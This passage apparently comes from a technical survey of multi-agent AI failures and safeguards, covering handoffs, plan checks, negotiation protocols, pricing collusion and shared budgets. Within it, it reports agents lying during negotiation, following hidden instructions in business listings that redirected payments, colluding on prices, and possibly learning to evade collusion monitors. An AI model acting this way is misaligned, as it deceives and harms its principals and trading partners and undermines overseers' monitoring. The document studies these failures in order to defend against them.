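*The Ineliminable Anchor* names a place to put a check for each group: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for accepting the finished work.

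Later work suggests that the checks themselves are a weak spot. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the list of failure types to agents carrying out investigations and found that approving a bad output separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other type. With Gemini-3-Flash, this happened in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. A run that ends in a wrong answer will often include a check that missed the error, which probably explains part of this gap.

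*Maat* (2026) notes that the list's percentages for individual failures changed between revisions, so the finding that about one failure in three comes from poor coordination is best treated as rough. The list is also based on systems that shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) instead studied agents that work for different principals and keep their own private information. In that setting, some failures on the list, such as losing a shared conversation history, can't occur, and new ones appear, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed ability.

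### Four points at which to check the work

**Required fields at a handoff.** In the second version of the travel example, the chatbot fills in a form with fields for the departure airport, destination, date and cabin class. The booking agent finds the airport and cabin class fields blank, stops, and asks the chatbot to get the missing details from the contractor. Ordinary code can also reject an incomplete form, so the check needn't depend on the booking agent noticing the blanks.

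A form doesn't show whether a value is a fact or a guess. A chatbot that has to name an airport, for example, may guess and enter the one for the head office. One remedy is to require a source for each value, such as the contractor's message or a staff record, and to have code look up the record. Reid and colleagues also recommend logging what each agent inferred as well as what it received, so an investigator can find where a false detail entered.

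Barrak tested a structured handoff that validated each agent's output and passed it on in a consistent format. With Claude in all three roles, accuracy on the programming questions rose from 61.4% to 97.6%. On the logic questions, the largest gain was about seven percentage points, and accuracy fell slightly for two line-ups. Most of the large gains were in line-ups that had done badly without the structure. Gemini working alone scored 99.2% on the programming questions, and the structured chains cost two to three times as much as a single model.

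Strict formats can cause failures too. On two of three test sets in *MASLab* (2025), a small model running one multi-agent method failed more often from wrongly formatted output than from wrong answers. Newer models probably handle formats better. A message rejected for its format at least produces a visible error, whereas a wrong assumption in free text usually doesn't.

**The whole plan before execution.** Some mistakes appear only when a checker sees all the steps together. For a conference trip, code can confirm that the flight lands before the conference opens, that the hotel dates match the flights, and that the total cost stays within the travel allowance. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a care-home robot that has to visit three rooms and bring water if a resident needs it.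 The paper's plan check would reject a route that enters a room during rest hours, or a plan that leaves out the water. A permission check would not catch the missing water, because it examines only the actions an agent attempts.

Code can check a plan only if the planner writes it as structured steps. The system also has to check the plan again whenever an agent changes it, which happens often because agents learn much of what they need to know only while working. For example, if the planned hotel is full, the booking agent may pick another one an hour from the venue, and the approval of the original plan doesn't cover that choice.

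Between steps, a program can compare each output with fixed rules, or a second model can flag outputs that look implausible. *Maat* uses fixed rules to check that required fields are present and that names and other details stay the same from one handoff to the next. A consistency rule would stop a booking that began with Sydney in Australia and ended with a ticket to Sydney in Nova Scotia. It wouldn't stop the contractor's original booking, because every step from the ticket onwards has the same wrong airport.

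Reid and colleagues recommend comparing the finished work with what the user asked for, because the agents can each do their own part correctly and still produce the wrong result together. The checker needs the user's own words. If it has only the form the chatbot filled in, it will pass a ticket that matches the form even when the form is wrong.

Even checking the ticket against the contractor's original message wouldn't catch a wrong departure city, because the contractor never said where they were flying from. A good final check would also use the contractor's home address or show them the itinerary before paying. Asking the contractor takes a few seconds, which is worthwhile for a nonrefundable ticket but not for every small purchase.

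### Long chains and contracts between components

Small error rates add up over a long chain. Suppose a job has 20 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, the errors are independent, and any one error ruins the result. The chance that the whole job succeeds is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818

or about 82%. To succeed 99% of the time overall, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time. Checks between steps are a cheaper way to get most of this improvement. If a check catches and corrects nine errors in ten without spoiling any correct work, each step's reliability rises to 99.9% and the whole job succeeds about 98% of the time.

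The assumption that errors are independent matters less here than one might expect. The job succeeds 80% of the time if the errors never occur in the same run, and 99% of the time if they always occur together. Shared weaknesses can therefore make a long chain more reliable than the simple calculation suggests, but they make checks less reliable because a checker with the same weakness misses the same errors.

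Engineers use assume-guarantee contracts to reason about such chains. Each contract guarantees a component's result if its inputs meet stated conditions. The booking agent's contract could guarantee a ticket that matches the form, assuming the form is complete and each value has a source. The chatbot's contract would guarantee such a form, assuming an employee sent the request. Because the chatbot's guarantee covers the booking agent's assumption, an engineer can test the two separately and still draw a conclusion about the pair.

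Contracts also help explain failures. In the plain-text version of the travel example, the booking agent received an incomplete request, so its assumption was false and its promise never applied. The remedy is to test the assumption at the handoff, before the agent acts. A component that uses a language model does not always keep its promise, even when its assumption holds, so each contract needs to include the probability that it will. Engineers have to estimate that probability from recorded runs, and again whenever someone replaces the model.

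### Are three layers of contracts required?

Bensalem and colleagues claim that safe agents need at least three layers of such contracts. They argue from when information becomes available:

1. A system can judge whether a plan fits the user's intentions and the rules before it observes the world. It should do so then, because physical actions often can't be undone.
2. Whether current conditions suit the plan depends on observations that don't exist until the agent is about to act. A corridor may be closed, for example.
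3. Whether a movement is safe depends on the movement itself. A resident may step in front of the robot.
4. A design with fewer than three stages therefore has to leave out one of these judgments, make one at the wrong time, or contain three stages inside a single component.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Under the last option in step 4, a single program that runs three checks at the right moments counts as three layers. The argument therefore shows that three checks are needed at three times, but not how many components should perform them. Bensalem and colleagues reply that an outsider can't separately audit stages hidden inside one program, which is a good practical reason to separate them but doesn't prove that they must be separate.

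The premises also suit robots better than office software. If an airline allows free cancellation for a day, checking a booking afterwards can be safe, which weakens step 1. An agent that only fills in forms has no movement to control, so step 3 may not apply to it. Such a system might need two stages or five.

Bensalem and colleagues designed their three-layer framework for a single agent. They say that several agents would need a fourth layer to trace the instructions in each message back to a person who authorised them, but they leave this to future work.

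The paper includes no experiment. Its worked example assigns illustrative reliabilities of 95%, 90% and 92% to the three layers, which guarantees an overall success rate of at least 77% regardless of how the failures overlap. If the middle layer's reliability falls to 75%, the guaranteed minimum drops to 62%, and raising the other two to 99% brings it back only to 73%. A firm therefore has good reason to improve its weakest check first.

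### Why agreement between agents is weak evidence

Designers often have several agents vote on an answer or have one agent criticise another's work. Voting works well when the agents' errors are independent. If three agents are each wrong 10% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, and the extra agents use more compute without improving accuracy.

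Real models fall somewhere in between. Reid and colleagues cite a study by a different Kim and colleagues, who evaluated more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A system that accepts any answer two models agree on would accept a wrong answer in about 60% of those cases. Some of this agreement could be chance, since two models guessing among the three wrong options on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. The 60% figure also doesn't measure how often both models are wrong.

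Agents built on the same model are likely to share even more errors. In Barrak's chains, when GPT-4o held all three roles, the final error rate on the logic and programming questions was the same as GPT-4o's average error rate as planner. Two rounds of review by the same model therefore produced no net improvement on those questions, though they did help on the exam questions. When Claude and Gemini took the later roles, errors on the logic questions fell from 28.6% to 19.4%. Gemini was also the stronger model, so some or all of that improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

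Agents can also talk each other into a mistake. Developers train models to be agreeable to users, and Reid and colleagues report that many models also give way to a majority of other agents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which other agents' criticism suppressed a correct minority view. In another case, later agents in a chain gave a confident probability without checking whether the evidence passed to them had any substance.

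A false belief can also spread through a shared file. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. Claude Sonnet looked for the list and created an empty file with a matching name, which the other agents then took as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it over four days, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Reid and colleagues point out that using a mix of models from different companies did not prevent the error from spreading. A label showing who had created the file, and on what evidence, would have helped more.

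The simplest way to improve a vote is to have each agent answer before it sees the others' answers. Reid and colleagues also suggest appointing an agent to argue the opposite case, changing the order in which agents speak, and shortening the record of the discussion so that repeated claims carry less weight. However, Chen found that summaries can leave out rules an agent is supposed to follow.

Mixing models can also reduce performance. In a small test by Kim and colleagues, centralised teams of mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. A second model is probably best kept for reviewing important decisions. Where code can check a fact against a database, that check is more useful than another vote.

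### Permitted steps in a harmful order

Suppose a company asks three agents to move its customer database to a new format. One manages storage, one schedules maintenance, and one carries out the migration. They produce this plan:

| Step | Reason | Permission check | Copies of the original data left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old backups | Free space for the migration | Allowed | The live database |
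| Pause tonight's backup | Avoid slowing the migration | Allowed | The live database |
| Rewrite the live database in the new format | Complete the task | Allowed | None |

Each agent has the authority to take its step and a sensible reason for doing so. But if the rewrite damages some records, the company has nothing to restore them from. The agents could do the same work safely in a different order, by backing up the database, rewriting it, testing the result, and only then deleting the old backups.

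Checking or voting on the steps one at a time can't find this problem, because each step is reasonable in isolation. A whole-plan check can find it by working out what would exist after each step and applying a rule that there must always be at least one tested copy. Someone has to write that rule beforehand. Without it, a reviewing model might notice the danger but might also miss it.

Checking is harder when the three agents never make a joint plan. Each does its own job on the same afternoon, so there is no list of steps to check. Reid and colleagues call the result diffuse causation, meaning that several reasonable actions together cause the harm and no single step is the decisive mistake. The company can still protect itself by giving the migration tool a contract that assumes a tested backup exists. The tool then checks for the backup immediately before it overwrites anything, and does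 not run if there isn't one.

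## Negotiation and binding commitments

A company can restore its own database from a backup, but it can't undo a purchase from another company without that company's cooperation. By the time anyone notices a mistake, the seller may have shipped the goods or hired subcontractors. A check therefore makes sense at the point where an agent's words become binding on its principal.

### Offers, acceptances and commitments

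An offer is a proposal of terms, such as 20 servers for $16,000 with delivery by Friday. An acceptance is a reply that agrees to those terms. A commitment is an agreement that binds the principals. When people trade, accepting an offer often creates a commitment immediately. With agents, a designer can separate acceptance from commitment, so that agents can make and accept offers without binding anyone.

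*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, where agents for customers and businesses talk in free text. A business can make an offer only by sending a structured list of items and prices, and a customer's agent can accept only by sending a payment that names that offer, so agreeing in the chat doesn't buy anything. However, the customer's agent sends the payment by itself, and no separate program checks whether the customer authorised it.

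Reid and colleagues recommend several controls that would help to fill this gap. Combined into one protocol, they could take a purchase through these states:

1. **Bargaining.** The agents exchange any messages they like. Nothing they write binds their principals.
2. **Proposed.** One agent submits the terms as structured data, including the quantity, total price, delivery date and an expiry time.
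3. **Acknowledged.** The other agent submits its own record of the terms.
4. **Committed.** A commitment service, which is ordinary code outside both agents, runs its checks and signs the agreement. The agreement now binds both principals.
5. **Clearing.** For a set period, either principal can still cancel, and the seller doesn't ship.
6. **Final.** The seller ships, and any later complaint goes to a dispute process.

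Before it signs, the service verifies four things:

- **Current authority.** The permission records, read at that moment, still allow the agent to buy these goods from this seller.
- **Price limit.** The total fits within the limit after the service adds the agent's other commitments. Otherwise an agent could get round a $5,000 limit by splitting a $16,000 order into four.
- **Identical terms.** The two agents' records match in every field.
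- **Human approval.** If the total is above a threshold, a named person has approved these exact terms.

As with the shared budget, the checks and the signature have to happen in one indivisible step, or the limit could change between them. The agents' records can also match even when the agents mean different things. The seller's agent may use "delivery date" for the day the goods leave the warehouse, and the buyer's agent for the day they arrive. Reid and colleagues therefore want the companies to agree on definitions beforehand. The marketplace's rules should also state that only a signed agreement is binding, because otherwise a seller could reasonably rely on an agent's "we have a deal".

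Payment companies have started to build parts of this. Bansal and colleagues describe a Google protocol that uses cryptographically signed "Mandates" for agents' payments. Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026. Reid and colleagues report that it lets the merchant and the banks recognise when an agent has made a purchase.

### A purchase made on an outdated limit

Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over a few days, during which the buyer realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's permission system. The agent read its limit only once, at the start, so it agrees to a price above the corrected limit, and the company has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

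Suppose the price was $16,000. Each control would have had a chance to catch the error at a different state:

| State | Control | Effect on the $16,000 purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | The agent re-reads its limit before each offer | Prevents the offer, if the agent remembers to check |
| Acknowledged | A program compares the two records | None, because both records show $16,000 |
| Before commitment | The service reads the current limit | Blocks the purchase, because the limit is now $10,000 |
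| Before commitment | A person approves anything over $5,000 | Blocks the purchase, if the person notices the price |
| Clearing | The buyer can cancel | Reverses the purchase, if the buyer looks in time |
| Final | Dispute process | May not help, because the seller did nothing wrong |

Reading the current limit is the most reliable of these controls, but it worked only because the buyer had already corrected the mistake. If nobody had noticed that $20,000 was wrong, the service would have approved the purchase, and only a person could have caught the error, at the approval step or during clearing.

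### Agents that ignore a correct limit

Agents sometimes overspend even when they have the right figure. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain with each other over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and property. Each model played both buyer and seller. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost, and the prompts told both sides to refuse any deal that broke their limits. These are the results for five of the models:

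| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

Buyers overspent only when their budgets were below the retail price, including in some cases where the only correct response was to walk away.

Newer models are less likely to accept contracts that lose money. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba over the quantity and price in a supply contract. The weakest group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and 0.0% for the strongest. Liang and Xu conclude that weaker models need an automated profit check and that lighter monitoring is enough for stronger ones. Running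 the check on every model still seems sensible, because comparing two numbers takes almost no compute and an attacker can hijack a strong model too.

### Bad deals within the limit

A limit check doesn't stop a buyer from overpaying within the limit. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, some buyers revealed their budget early, despite an instruction in their prompt not to unless necessary. Sellers then quoted prices close to that figure, sometimes above the list price, and the buyers accepted. A firm could prevent this by keeping the real limit in the commitment service and giving the agent only a lower target, since the agent can't reveal a figure it never received. The agent would then walk away from some deals that the firm would have accepted, unless it could request a higher target.

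Buyers with larger budgets also got smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the largest and smallest budgets. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that agents bargain less when they have more to spend. But part of the gap is probably automatic, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price needs a discount to stay within it.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested bargaining with real goods. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then traded for them without asking for approval, which Anthropic does not recommend outside an experiment. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of three parallel simulated markets, each employee had a 50% chance of getting a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45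 less, and the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

Employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair, so a firm can't rely on complaints to find out that its agent bargains badly. It could instead rerun a sample of its negotiations with another model and compare the prices.

An agent's share of the gains can depend on its instructions as well as its model, so buying the strongest model is not a complete solution. Liang and Xu found that Alibaba's best Qwen model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models, while Google's kept 48%. The cost of delay stated in the agents' instructions explained 90% of the variation that the experiment produced in how they split the gains. But in *Project Deal*, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect, possibly because Anthropic's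 employees only asked for a bargaining style, while Liang and Xu gave their agents explicit numbers that both sides knew.

Bansal and colleagues found that customers' agents, even those using strong models, chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. A business could therefore gain more from replying quickly than from lowering its price. A marketplace could probably reduce this advantage by holding offers for a few seconds and releasing them together, because the strongest models showed little preference for businesses near the top of a list of search results.

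### False claims and reputation

Agents can also make bad deals because the other side lies. Bansal and colleagues tested this with business descriptions that contained fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants and hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Hidden instructions often redirected all payments made by GPT-4o and two small open models, and fake awards and reviews also won extra payments from the small models.

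An agent can make a false claim even if its principal is honest. In *Project Deal*, one agent explained a slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. The lie was harmless, but an agent could invent a delivery record or a rival bid in the same way. Reid and colleagues point out that a principal may promise fair dealing while its agent settles on a deceptive strategy during the negotiation.

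The most direct defence is to verify important claims outside the conversation. For example, a bank can certify that a buyer has enough money without revealing the balance. A buyer can also require the seller to put a claim such as "new, not refurbished" into the signed terms, which makes a breach easier to prove.

Reputation systems record how an agent has behaved and show the record to future trading partners. These systems need lasting identities, because otherwise a dishonest agent can return under a new name. In open environments, reputation scores may also come from other agents' reports, and a group of agents can coordinate their reports to inflate a score.

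Reputation systems work worst against an agent that behaves well until cheating becomes worthwhile. An agent could complete 50 honest deals worth $20 each, earn a perfect score, and then take $10,000 without delivering anything. Large purchases are safer if a third party or program holds the payment until the goods arrive. Reid and colleagues recommend such binding mechanisms, including smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically.

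### How pricing agents reach high prices without communicating

Suppose two shops sell the same item, which costs them $10. They set prices in whole dollars, and 100 customers a day buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match. At $20, each shop earns $500 a day. If one shop cuts its price to $19, it gets every customer and earns $900 that day. But if the other shop responds and the two keep undercutting each other until both charge $11, each earns only $50 a day from then on.

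Let δ be the value a shop places today on a dollar of tomorrow's profit, between 0 and 1. Keeping the price at $20 is the better choice when

500/(1 − δ) ≥ 900 + 50δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 8/17, or about 0.47. Most businesses value tomorrow's profit almost as much as today's, so both shops do better by keeping the price high. They don't need to send each other messages. Each only has to see the other's price and expect retaliation. This shows that high prices can last, but not that pricing agents will reach them, because low prices are stable too.

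The main evidence from a real market predates language-model agents. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They inferred which stations used it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. In their 2020 draft, margins rose only at stations that had competitors. If better demand prediction were the only cause, margins should have risen at isolated stations too. Where two stations competed, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did, according to a working-paper version. Reid and colleagues cite a figure of about 36% for markets with two or three stations.

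Language models can arrive at prices above the competitive level much faster than older learning algorithms. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales, and its prompt asked it to maximise long-term profit but did not mention cooperation. The agents quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level. They earned nearly as much as a monopolist would when their prompts repeated the focus on long-term profit. Prompts that mentioned selling more by cutting prices led to prices that were lower but still elevated. The findings also hold for GPT-5.2, according to an August 2026 version of the paper.

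Fish and colleagues also tested the cause by replacing an agent's written reasoning mid-simulation with text about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, which suggests that fear of a price war is part of the explanation.

The design of pricing agents can affect whether prices stay high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer, as in the two-shop example. Agents kept prices high when they saw an unsummarised record of recent periods, including rivals' prices, and set a new price every period. Prices moved towards the competitive level when agents instead saw summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing only every 25 periods. Because the two designs differ in several ways, the comparison doesn't show which difference matters most. Hiding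 rivals' prices from only one of the two agents didn't reliably prevent high prices. In some of these markets, one agent set a high price and the other learned to stay just below it, so both charged well above cost.

### Detecting collusion across a market

Reid and colleagues suggest that a marketplace monitor agents' reasoning for signs of collusion and look for sellers whose prices move together. Suspicious patterns could trigger an automatic suspension. The experiment by Fish and colleagues supports monitoring the reasoning, since the agents' reasoning affected their prices. But Reid and colleagues warn that developers who train agents to avoid triggering the monitor may teach them to collude in ways that are harder to detect.

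Price patterns are hard to interpret. Honest sellers also raise their prices together when a supplier becomes more expensive, so the marketplace must compare prices with costs. A search for matching prices could also miss the alternating pattern that Bichler and colleagues found, in which one agent repeatedly undercuts another's high price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several goods to produce and divided the market between them, which might look like ordinary specialisation. An unusual pattern is therefore a good reason to investigate a seller, but probably not enough to suspend one automatically.

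Testing before deployment can help if it covers the whole system. Bichler and colleagues argue that auditing the model and prompt is not enough, because an agent's price data and how often it acts also affect the outcome. A marketplace could ask sellers to test their agents against each other with the same data feeds they will use in practice. Slowing price changes would probably help less. In the two-shop example, even if prices could change only once a week, undercutting would be worthwhile only if a shop valued profit next week at less than half as much as the same profit this week.

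### Cooling-off periods and disputes

A cooling-off period gives the principal time to find a mistake before the seller ships. It works only if someone reviews the terms, so the commitment service should send them to the principal immediately. The cooling-off period can't protect confidential data that the buyer's agent has already disclosed.

The right to cancel burdens the other side. A buyer's agent could commit to five sellers, wait for prices to fall, and cancel the four worst deals, while each seller holds stock for it. A small cancellation fee would discourage this and still let a company get out of a $16,000 mistake. Short cancellation periods also make more sense for goods whose prices change quickly.

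For cases where cancellation is no longer possible, Reid and colleagues want the companies' agreement to specify an arbitrator, what counts as evidence and an authoritative reading of the terms. The protocol's signed records provide much of this evidence, but they don't always help the case of the company that made the mistake. If the buyer's own service approved the server purchase, the record would support the seller's case. In open environments there may be no agreed forum for disputes, which makes checks before commitment more important.

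The case for these procedures rests mainly on experience with human commerce. The protocol Bansal and colleagues tested had no refund action, so their results don't show how agents would behave if they could cancel.

### The cost in speed

One objection to delays and approvals is that they remove the speed that made agents useful. A company that uses an agent to negotiate thousands of small contracts doesn't want an employee to read each one, and Reid and colleagues accept that human review makes a system slower and harder to scale.

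Agents can bargain at full speed, and code can check authority, limits and matching terms almost instantly. Only purchases above the threshold have to wait for a person's approval. The average price in *Project Deal* was about $20, so with a $100 threshold, nearly all of those deals would have gone through without approval. However, approval doesn't catch many small losses, such as the 1% to 2% extra that weaker buyers paid in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. Sampling completed deals is a better way to find those.

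Some of the speed also has little value. When agents accept the first offer they receive, waiting a few seconds for others may get the buyer a better price. In other cases, delay can reduce the gains from a deal. Liang and Xu found that agents took about three rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and estimated that this would waste 21% to 34% of the possible gains if every extra round were expensive. They chose that cost as a stress test, so the estimate doesn't measure what a typical company would lose by waiting an hour for approval.

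A few kinds of deal happen too fast for even a short pause. Advertising exchanges clear their auctions in milliseconds, so nobody can approve each bid or cancel it afterwards. A company that uses agents in these auctions has to set their limits in advance and rely on code to enforce them.

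## Sharing limited resources among agents

Agents often share a limited resource, such as a team budget, a few test servers or a daily allowance of credits for a paid software service. How much one agent can safely take then depends on what the others are taking, so its limit is harder to set in advance than if it had its own budget.

### Four ways that sharing fails

| Failure | Example | Control |
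|---|---|---|
| Overspending on an old balance | Two agents read the same balance, and each spends most of it | Agents reserve money before spending it |
| Depletion | Ten agents use a daily allowance of credits freely, and it runs out by noon | A quota on each agent's use, or a price for it |
| Deadlock | One agent has locked the database and needs the test server, while another has the server and needs the database | All agents request resources in the same order |
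| Starvation | A job that needs all eight processors never starts, because small jobs take each processor as it becomes free | Requests gain priority as they wait |

Agents can use up a shared resource even when they all read the balance correctly. In a similar example from Reid and colleagues, no agent has a reason to save credits, and when the credits run out, even the agents that used few have to stop.

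Sterling distinguishes safety requirements (bad things don't happen) from liveness requirements (good things eventually happen). Overspending breaks a safety requirement, while deadlock and starvation break liveness requirements.

### Reserving credits before spending them

A reservation sets aside part of a pool for one agent before it spends anything. A pool service, which is ordinary code outside the agents, keeps this rule true at all times:

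spent + reserved ≤ pool

When an agent asks to reserve *r* credits, the service grants the request only if spent + reserved + *r* is no more than the pool. It checks the total and records the reservation in one indivisible step, for the same reason as in the two-agent budget example. Spending moves credits from "reserved" to "spent", which leaves the sum unchanged, and releasing unused credits lowers it. Only a new reservation can raise the sum, and the service checks every one, so spent + reserved never exceeds the pool.

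Suppose agents A, B and C share 1,000 credits:

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reserves 400 | 0 | 400 | 600 |
| B reserves 400 | 0 | 800 | 200 |
| C asks for 400 and has to wait | 0 | 800 | 200 |
| A spends 250 and releases 150 | 250 | 400 | 350 |
| B spends 300 and crashes | 550 | 100 | 350 |
| B's reservation expires | 550 | 0 | 450 |
| C reserves 400 | 550 | 400 | 50 |

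C is still 50 credits short after A releases its unused credits. The credits C needs are reserved for B, which has crashed and can't release them. Without an expiry time on B's reservation, C would wait forever.

Expiry creates a problem if B restarts later and tries to spend its last 100 credits. If that payment went through and C spent its full 400, the total would be 1,050. The service can prevent this by giving each reservation a unique number and rejecting any payment that uses an expired one. B then has to make a new request. As with other payment checks, this works only if B can't pay without going through the service.

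B may also have sent a payment just before it crashed. The service should keep those credits reserved until it has checked whether the payment succeeded. Otherwise, it could allocate credits to C that B has already spent.

Language-model agents can spend several minutes on one step, so a one-minute expiry would take credits from agents that are still working, but a long expiry leaves credits idle after an agent crashes. One solution is a short expiry that the agent's software renews while the agent is running. The service should also limit the number of renewals, in case an agent gets stuck in a loop.

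### Deadlock and starvation

Reservations can cause deadlocks too. Suppose A and B each reserve 500 credits and then each need 200 more. Each waits for the other to release some, but neither will release any until it finishes. The deadlock ends when a reservation expires, but at least one agent may lose its work. Making each agent reserve everything in one request prevents the problem, although an agent that plans as it works may not know the total at the start.

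The usual way to prevent deadlock over separate resources, such as a database and a server, is to number them and make every agent request them in increasing order. An agent can then wait only for a resource with a higher number than any it already holds. If agent A waits for a resource held by B, and B waits for one held by C, B's wait is for a higher-numbered resource than A's. The numbers keep rising along the chain, so it can't lead back to A and form the circle that a deadlock requires.

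*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on a classic deadlock puzzle. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, nobody can eat. Copies of one model played all five philosophers, acting simultaneously without exchanging messages. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. A program that chose random legal moves deadlocked in only 13.3%.

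With 20 to 30 runs per model, these figures don't support a reliable ranking. The benchmark also counted a deadlock as soon as it occurred, even though a philosopher could still have put a fork down. The more useful finding is how much simple changes helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model that received all of them:

| Change | Runs that deadlocked |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One round of messages before each move | 86.7% |
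| Three rounds of messages before each move | 0% |
| An instruction to think about what the others will do | 5% |
| A rule about which fork to pick up first | 0% |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% |

The fork rule is the fix that uses the fewest model calls; three rounds of messages took four to five times as many. However, the agents were only instructed to follow it, and 20 successful runs are still consistent with a true deadlock rate of up to 16%. A service that refuses requests made in the wrong order would remove that uncertainty.

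Copies of the same model are prone to these clashes because they tend to reason alike. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, calculate how far randomness can help. If two agents choose among eight targets with the same probabilities, they pick the same one at least one time in eight. To divide all eight without a clash, they have to avoid each other four times as the targets run out. The chance of this is at most

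7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27

Giving the agents different roles, or simply assigning targets to them, avoids this limit.

Later models still deadlocked when they took turns instead of acting at the same time. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), Hasan and BusiReddyGari found deadlocks in 10% of runs with Claude Opus 4.7, 30% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 53% with GPT-5.4. Mistral-Small deadlocked in 17% of runs, but its philosophers never ate. It still scored almost as well as Claude because the scoring gave a large bonus for avoiding deadlock. A firm testing its own agents should therefore count finished tasks as well as deadlocks.

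Preventing starvation, in which an agent waits forever, can leave resources idle. In the reservation example, 350 credits are free while C waits for 400. Suppose a fourth agent, D, asks for 100. If the service grants D's request, it puts idle credits to use, but a steady stream of small requests could keep C waiting forever. If the service makes D wait, C is guaranteed a turn, provided that other reservations eventually end, but 350 credits stay idle in the meantime. The service could let small requests go ahead of C for a limited time, say ten minutes, and then save every free credit for C.

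### Quotas, priorities, prices and auctions

The reservation rule keeps agents within the pool, but it doesn't determine who should get the credits. Reid and colleagues recommend that the shared infrastructure control consumption through quotas, rationing or prices, and they warn that an agent may misreport its need or priority. The main methods differ in what they need to know and in how easily an agent can exploit them:

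| Method | What it needs to know | What an agent gains by overstating its need |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | How much each agent should get | Nothing, unless its claims affect the quota |
| Priority | Which tasks are most urgent | An earlier turn, at no cost |
| Price | The price at which demand matches supply | Extra credits, but it has to pay for them |
| Auction | How much each agent will bid | A better chance of winning, but it may overpay |

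A quota based on what agents say they need is easy to exploit. Suppose agents A, B and C each need 400 credits, and the service divides 1,000 credits in proportion to their requests. If each agent requests what it needs, each gets about 333. If C requests 800 instead, it gets 500 and the others get 250 each. C then has 100 credits that it doesn't need, while A and B are each 150 short. If all three double their requests, each gets about 333 again, but the requests no longer reflect what the agents need.

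Equal shares solve this problem if the service gives no agent more than it asks for and divides the remainder equally among the others. If three agents request 200, 400 and 600 credits from a pool of 1,000, they get 200, 400 and 400. The last agent can't get more by asking for 900. This rule is a sensible default when the tasks matter about equally, but it can't favour an urgent task.

A system can rank agents' requests for a shared resource by priority, but an agent shouldn't set its own priorities, because it loses nothing by calling every task urgent. An employee or the orchestrator can assign them by type of task. Another option is to give each agent a small number of urgent requests per day, so that it has to save them for the tasks that matter most.

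Prices and auctions use the agents' own information about the value of their work. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an hour on a server is worth $30 to A, $50 to B and $40 to C. If each bids its true value, B wins and pays $40. If C exaggerates and bids $60, it wins but pays $50 for an hour worth $40 to it, a loss of $10.

This reasoning assumes that each agent bears the cost of its bids. An agent that can spend its employer's money without limit loses nothing by overbidding. A fixed budget helps, but if unspent money disappears at the end of the day, the agent has no reason to save any. Letting the money carry over gives the agent a reason to save, if it is also instructed to value future work. When agents from different companies compete, prices also favour the richest buyer, whose task may not be the most important.

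### Fishing simulations

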